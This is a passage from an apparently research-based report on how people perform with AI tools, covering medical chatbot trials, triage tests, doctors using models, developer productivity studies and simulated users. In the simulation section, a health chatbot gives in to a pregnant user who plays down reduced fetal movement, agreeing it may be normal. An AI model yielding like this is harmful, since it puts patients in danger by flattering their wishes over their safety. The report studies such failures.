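In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial to measure how much difference this makes. The University of Oxford describes the trial as the largest user study of language models for medical decisions by the public (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026).

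Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do: stay at home, book a routine appointment with a general practitioner, get urgent primary care, go to accident and emergency, or call an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Each included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

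Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each. For each scenario, they chose one of the five courses of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. This gave 600 answers per group.

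### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked them the same questions. Their results make it possible to follow the right answer from the model to the person:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
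| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model chooses the right course of action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, that share fell by 26 percentage points, to about 69%. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Llama 3 did best with the full scenario and Command R+ worst, but Command R+ named a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations. The margins of error overlap, so this reversal may be due to chance.

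The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that no more than about 48% of the control group's answers included one. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors had marked as red flags.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses did not lower the score. A model that replies with a long list therefore has an advantage over participants, who named 1.33 conditions on average.

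The choice of what to do next allows only one answer, and it matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. The loss was smaller here. The models were right in 56.3% of cases on average, and participants across all four groups were right in 43.0%. None of the groups with a chatbot differed significantly from the control group. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

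Despite these results, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions. A company relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that its chatbot was helping.

### What happened in the conversations

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why so much information was lost. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant playing a patient with gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the possible replies.

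The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model gave a correct reply, then added wrong suggestions when the user gave more detail. In another, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. One participant was given part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, the user had to recognise it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One explained that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Some users did catch errors. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, a pain usually caused by kidney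 stones, one participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

In the trial's best-known example, two participants described to GPT-4o a case of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o recommended emergency care to one and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, pointed out that one user had written of the "worst headache ever" and the other of a "terrible" headache.

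Bean and colleagues also note that only one of the two users mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. This was presumably the user whom GPT-4o told to go to hospital, since a sudden, severe headache is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. If so, the model was responding to a real medical difference between the messages. The other user had read in the scenario that the headache was sudden but did not pass this on. Testing GPT-4o on the full scenario could not have revealed this problem, because the full scenario includes that detail.

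A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Such questions contribute a lot to diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Better questions would recover only part of what the trial's participants lost. Suppose a new chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, about as often as the old models did when given the full scenario. Participants in the trial kept a relevant suggestion in their final answers at most about half of the time. At that rate, no more than about 48% of final answers would include a relevant condition, roughly what the control group may have achieved without a chatbot.

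### Real patients and newer models

Participants read about an illness instead of having one, so real patients could do better or worse than they did. A real patient can check whether her neck is stiff when the chatbot asks, and she has more reason to take care than someone earning £2.25 for the task. But she may be in pain or frightened, and she has no doctor's summary of her symptoms to copy from. *More than Decision Support* (2026) gets closer to real use by having patients keep diaries of their conversations with chatbots and what their doctors told them. Such diaries show what people type, but without a control group they can't show whether the chatbot helped.

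The scenarios may also have been unusually hard. In four earlier studies cited in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, lay people chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases, compared with 43% here. Those studies used different cases, so the comparison is rough.

Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what people would use instead. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told KIOS that he encourages patients to use chatbots because medical care is hard to afford and the advice is much better than nothing. His view is consistent with the trial's results, because the control group had the internet and a good public health website. The results suggest that the chatbots of 2024 added little for people who have both.

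OpenAI objected that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and said it had since addressed some of the concerns. That may be true, but no comparable trial of the public using 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so nobody knows whether the gap between the models and their users has narrowed. Bean's team plans a similar study in other countries and languages. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* points out that other research on whether people follow chatbots' advice has mostly recorded what people say they would do, which limits its usefulness here.

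A small test from July 2026 suggests that newer models still often give advice without first getting the relevant facts. Hua and colleagues sent vague opening messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one case, the patient complained of vomiting and thought it might be food poisoning. Only later messages mentioned that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. None of the three models' first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines.

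Across four cases and three models, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 also asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, but a patient who feels ill may stop reading before she reaches them. When the researchers added a general instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 replies began with self-care advice. An ordinary edit to a product's instructions could therefore change these conversations even if the model stays the same. But the test had only four cases and no human users, so it can't show how many patients would answer the questions.

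### ChatGPT Health and 60 written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it without users. The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history, the other also with measurements such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

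ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. For patients who could safely have stayed at home, it recommended more care than they needed in 34% of responses when it was given measurements and 95% when it was not. Few people at home have laboratory results to type in. In borderline cases, its recommendations changed 13.3% of the time when remarks played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise, though only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care.

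The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, the ones where the emergency department was the single right answer. Two were versions of an asthma attack and two were versions of diabetic ketoacidosis. With 16 variations each, they produced 64 responses, of which 33 recommended too low a level of care. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Together, the two sets give a failure rate of 17%. The same reviewer pointed out that most of the variations hardly affected the responses, so the study amounts to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

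Reviewers also objected to the form of the messages. Each one told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided, ask no questions and reply with a letter from A to D and a confidence score. Patients don't write like that, and OpenAI also said the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that uniform messages let them isolate the effect of a single change. They also argued that complete and orderly information makes the task easier, so real patients would probably get no better advice.

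Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the form of the messages matters. They gave the same 60 cases to six recent models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself, in four formats. The table shows the results for the four emergencies:

| Message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
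|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | Letter with explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, no instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |

The replies are less alarming than the 50% figure. For diabetic ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones (the acids involved) immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or she could not check them. The language models that scored the replies counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such advice appropriate, and also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

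Across all 60 cases, accuracy varied only between 79% and 84%. Rewriting the messages in a patient's words lowered accuracy when the models answered in free text, but not when they answered with a single letter, so the results do not show that ordinary language generally makes the advice worse. Because the models produced new replies for each format, Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot say how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring.

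### What a test without users can show

Sending a model fixed messages is the most controlled way to learn how it responds to them. A developer can change one phrase, repeat the test many times and run the same cases on the next version. The test can also reveal faults that need fixing regardless of how users behave. ChatGPT Health should display a banner with a crisis helpline when someone describes suicidal thoughts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it did so in only 4 of 14 written cases, and did not do so consistently in the most serious ones.

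Such a test scores only the model's reply, which often leaves part of the decision to the patient. In the experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text replies made the recommendation depend on something the model did not know, such as a blood sugar reading. A chatbot might tell 100 people with diabetic ketoacidosis to check their ketones and to go to the emergency department if the level is high or they cannot check. If everyone followed this advice, all 100 would go. If 30 put off the check until morning and ten stopped reading too soon, only 60 would go that day, but the chatbot's test score would be the same.

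ChatGPT Health tended to recommend too much care when given written cases. In Bean's trial, which used different models, people with chatbots did not rate their cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did. The two results do not conflict because the models differed, but a forecast of hospital visits based only on the written cases could easily be wrong.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest preparing the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask questions during a test. This would show whether a model asks the right questions, but not whether a patient would answer them or act on the advice. Adam Mahdi, a co-author of the Oxford trial, wants developers to test chatbots with a wide range of real users, much as drug companies run clinical trials. In the Oxford trial, neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real users would fare.

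### Doctors using language models

Early studies found that language models gave doctors little or no help, although doctors might be expected to avoid most of these losses because they know which symptoms to report and can judge the suggestions they get back. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial of doctors using GPT-4, by Goh and colleagues, as evidence that language models did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning. They also cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

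*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) found a benefit in a trial with a much newer model. The trial asked 101 American generalists to write treatment plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The cases came from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, so a plan scored well if it included the important actions and avoided harmful ones.

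The doctors scored higher when they had access to AI. Some doctors with access did not use it, and the difference between those who did and those who did not was even larger. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

The gains were modest, and doctors with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. When doctors used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and sending more messages was not associated with better results. They often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans with these recommendations added would have outscored both the doctors and the AI. But someone would have to pick out the good recommendations without knowing the specialists' ratings, and the participants in Bean's trial were poor at a similar task.

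Following the AI without question would not have been safe either. Depending on the system, its recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% if the doctor had done nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor can correct only by thinking of something the AI did not mention. The models also did worse when doctors changed details of a case in ways that should not have affected treatment, so even a doctor's description of a patient can affect the advice.

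The improvement since Goh's trial may be due to better models, but doctors have also had more practice with them, and the newer trial tested treatment plans rather than diagnosis. We also cannot yet conclude that medical training explains why Wu's doctors benefited from AI and Bean's participants did not, because the doctors had a newer model and a different task. To separate these explanations, researchers could give doctors and lay people the same cases and randomly assign each person an old model, a new one or none.

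In a clinic, the result also depends on whether staff remember to use the AI or want to. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, built an assistant that comments on a clinician's notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the first version showed early promise for patient safety, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then set out to redesign it to appear at key decisions without causing alert fatigue. If an assistant prevented errors in ten of every 100 visits in which clinicians used it, using it in 60% of visits would prevent errors in six of every 100 visits overall. The number would be lower if clinicians mostly skipped the assistant when they were confident but wrong.

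## Programmers' speed with AI tools: forecasts and measurements

Early trials mostly found that AI coding tools saved programmers time. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied programmers using AI on their own projects, which is closer to ordinary work. It also collected forecasts before anyone knew the result, so we can compare them with what happened.

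### A trial on real projects

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly work on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task, and if so, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All developers reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. They completed 136 tasks with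 AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, at an average of two hours each. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not appear more productive by splitting one job into several or writing longer code.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them details of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and offered them more money for more accurate predictions.

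| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly longer, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this difference.

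The developers were wrong about how much AI helped overall, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and it slowed them down most where they expected the least help.

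### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell whether the other ten contributed. The trial was too small to test each cause separately, so they call this analysis speculative.

Familiarity with the code was one of the five factors. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks developers already knew well, where they needed less help. One developer who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git thought AI had saved him three hours on it. The size of the projects also seems to have mattered, since developers reported that the AI made unwanted edits in other parts of the code.

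Checking the AI's output took time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code. In a sample of screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output and another 4% waiting for it, which would be about 11 minutes and five minutes of a 119-minute task. They also had to write prompts. The AI reduced the time they spent coding and searching for information, but by less than the extra work added.

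The AI also lacked information that the developers had never written down. For example, one developer explained that a line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data. The projects also had high standards. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution, but it typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

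The fifth cause was the developers' optimism. They were free to stop using the AI, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have avoided most of the delay. Their mistaken belief that the AI was saving them time may therefore have made the team slower.

The evidence on several other explanations is unclear. Developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may also have done more within each task. They wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to the forecast length of the task, but the increase could be due to chance. Those who said AI led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others. More practice might have helped, but developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more experience than that seemed to be faster with AI. After publication,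 a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience all along, and including that person's tasks reduced the apparent gain from about 25% to roughly zero.

Becker and colleagues found little evidence that the developers had used outdated models or broken the rules. Most had used the best models then available, and only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI showed a developer using it.

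### The follow-up and the developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' result was far from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

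METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them, it saves her four hours out of 20, or 20%. If she withholds three of those four, the remaining seven tasks take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the trial would measure a saving of only 7%.

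METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. The time measurements had also become less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task on its own) was running.

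METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more. The 2025 slowdown therefore applies to experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, and this study design can no longer produce a reliable updated figure.

### Counting code, pull requests and releases

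Researchers who use records of ordinary work don't need to ask anyone to give up AI, but they have to choose what to count. A developer saves a set of related changes as a "commit". When the work is ready, she submits a "pull request", a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. A "release" is a finished version for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI with similar ones from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. With the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, the increase was 140%, and with agents that work independently it was 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all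 three kinds of tool on different measures:

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If code and human work count equally, this elasticity gives the following formula for a single stage:

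output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human work, and both are 1 before AI arrives. Doubling the code raises output by only 21%. If the human work stays the same, no amount of code can raise output by more than 26%.

The study relies mostly on public projects, and developers chose when to start using AI. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had increased overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

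*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. In April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

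That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. For their main estimate, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and found a gain of 1.46 times. Little of the gain came immediately, and most built up as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The company had paid for unlimited use of AI, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

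Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least in large, mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

### How review can absorb the gain

Suppose a team writes 100 pull requests a week and has time to review 120. With AI, it can write 200. If every pull request still needs a full review, the team can merge only 120, so its output rises by 20% although its members write twice as fast. To merge more, it has to spend more time on review or review less carefully. Someone who had measured only the programmers' speed could not tell which the team would choose.

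At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. An approval without a comment does not show whether the reviewer read the code.

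Human review also slowed down. After adjustment for size, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. The company's chosen measure, the number of merged pull requests, did not reflect any of this.

The company did not undo changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Review is also thin in open-source projects, where, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

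### What the forecasting error shows

METR's first trial had only 16 developers, and the true slowdown may have been as small as 2%. Even then, the developers would have been wrong by 22 percentage points when they estimated, after finishing the work, that AI had saved them 20% of their time. One reason may be that they did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

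The machine-learning experts presumably knew the models better than the economists did, but their forecast was no more accurate. They may have overestimated how well the models would work on such large projects, so their error doesn't prove that they misjudged only the people. Even a forecaster who knew that developers would reject most of the suggestions would have had to predict how long they would spend checking them, and whether they would stop using a tool that slowed them down.

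People may also answer a different question from the one that matters to their employer. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do, the time it saves on the tasks they now choose, and the increase in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend 38 hours of her week on analysis, which AI does not speed up, and two hours building a chart tool that would have taken 22 hours without AI. The same work would have taken her 60 hours instead of 40 without AI, so she seems to be 1.5 times as fast. But she would never have built the tool without AI, so the real gain is only the tool's value minus the value of the two hours of analysis she could have done instead.

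In a survey by METR (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR was able to examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

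Counts of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming each line is as good as before, he estimates that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree.

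METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with experimental results for the same people on the same measure, so nobody knows whether an error of about 40 points is typical, or whether users of newer tools make it too. Self-reports can also miss effects on the rest of the team. A programmer who says she is twice as fast may be right about her own work without knowing how much longer her colleagues now spend reviewing it.

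## Methods for predicting how a team will behave

The experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points, so an organisation needs more than expert opinion to predict how a team will perform. It can test the model alone, use another model to simulate the user, fit a formula to people's past decisions, run a trial, or monitor the team after release. Methods that observe more of what people do generally cost more and take longer.

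A forecast can be wrong about the level of performance or about which option is best. A buyer can still choose between two chatbots using a test that always gives scores 20 points too high, but not using one whose scores are unrelated to how well people do with each chatbot.

### Tests of the model alone

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from doctors' licensing exams. Bean and colleagues checked whether scores on these questions would have predicted the results of their trial with members of the public. They gave the three models from the trial the 236 questions in MedQA, a popular set of exam questions, that involved the conditions in their ten scenarios. This produced 30 comparisons, one for each pairing of model and scenario.

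The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for choosing what to do in 26. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's exam score would not reliably predict how its users did. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, for which the human pass mark is about 60%, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

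An exam question gives the model every relevant fact and a short list of possible answers, so it measures how often the model is right when someone else has already decided what matters. The trial's participants had to decide that for themselves. With only ten scenarios, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship, but a weak relationship would not have helped a developer much.

In practical work, people must take further steps to turn a good answer into a good result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, to do laboratory work with help from either the internet or language models. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. A prediction of a large benefit, based on the models' knowledge of biology, would have been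 wrong for these beginners. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person in a test. Bean and colleagues gave a simulated user their scenarios and the two questions that participants had to answer, and told it to consult a chatbot before answering. They ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

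The simulated users did better than people. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, whereas people using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. The simulated users also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, so a simulation like this cannot represent a case that half of all patients would get right.

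Bean and colleagues then tested whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated users were also hard for people. They fitted a line relating the two sets of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated users was also ten points easier for people. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, and only GPT-4o's was clearly above zero. Slopes below 1 are partly to be expected, because the simulated users' scores were nearly all 0% or 100% and so more spread out than people's. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no sign of a relationship.

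This was a simple simulation, and a more sophisticated one might have done better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The people and the simulators played the customer with the same AI agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator resembled people, from 0 to 100. The score combines the simulator's style, how much information it gave at a time, how it handled uncertainty, how it reacted to problems, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained specially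 for such roles did worse than the best general-purpose models.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the simulator with the highest completion rate would expect the agent to fail 22 of every 100 customers, when the agent would actually fail 36. The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a person might write only that she needed help with a return. The GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

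The company could not correct for this by subtracting a standard amount, because the agent did worse with the four specially trained simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. One of these simulators sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In a small test, telling a simulator to behave more like a person brought some of its habits closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

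To predict over-reliance, a simulator would also have to react as people do when the AI is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with one that a simulator wrote for the same conversation. People who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, based on a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

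This simulator's responses depended more on whether ChatGPT was right than people's did. When ChatGPT challenged a user's claim, the simulator pushed back 49% of the time if ChatGPT was wrong and 21% if it was right. People pushed back 24% and 19% of the time. When ChatGPT endorsed a mistaken claim, the simulator sometimes corrected it, even though it was supposed to play a user who believed the claim. A developer who used the simulator to estimate how often people dispute an AI's errors would get a figure at least twice as high as the true one.

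Two simulators based on Claude models reacted to disagreement more as people did, but they pushed back far too often. Huang's figures also rely on language models to judge who was right and what counted as pushing back, and the analysis by correctness was not planned in advance. The figures are a good reason to check each simulator against people, but they don't measure simulators in general.

### Simulation as a first filter

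Simulation takes few resources and is repeatable, and a single believable conversation can expose a fault. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) simulated users of three WhatsApp health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. Local staff compared the simulated users with samples of real conversations and corrected the simulated users until they seemed representative.

The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. In one conversation, a woman who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. When she said that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that the reduced movement could be normal. Developers can see that this reply is dangerous without knowing how common such conversations are, and they can add safeguards before a patient encounters it.

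Mittal and colleagues instructed the simulated users to play down their symptoms, so the results cannot show how often real patients would do this or how many would be harmed. Two of the six authors also work for the company behind the simulation tool.

Simulation is riskier for choosing between products. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot and can test only three with people. If simulated scores are as unrelated to people's results as they were for naming conditions in Bean's study, keeping the three highest-scoring versions gives her a 15% chance of keeping the best one, the same as picking three at random. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. If it doesn't, the developer cannot use the simulator to choose between versions.

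### Formulas fitted to people's decisions

An analyst can fit a formula to records of people's decisions and use it to predict how the same people would work with a different AI. The simplest formula is a threshold rule, in which a person accepts the AI's answer when her confidence in her own is below a set level, and otherwise keeps her own. To use it, the analyst has to know how often the person is confident, how often she is right when confident and when unsure, and how often the AI is right when she is unsure.

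Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose a probabilistic version in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, in which the person still ignores the AI when she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows it with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases in which it agrees with her. They cite experiments suggesting that people lose trust in an AI mainly when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about.

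The two rules can disagree about whether an upgrade would help. Consider an invented doctor with 1,000 cases. She is confident in 600 and right in 540 of them. In the other 400 she is unsure, and would be right in 240 without help. A new version of her AI is better at the cases that she finds hard, but contradicts her more often on the rest:

| | Current AI | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI right when she is unsure | 80% | 85% |
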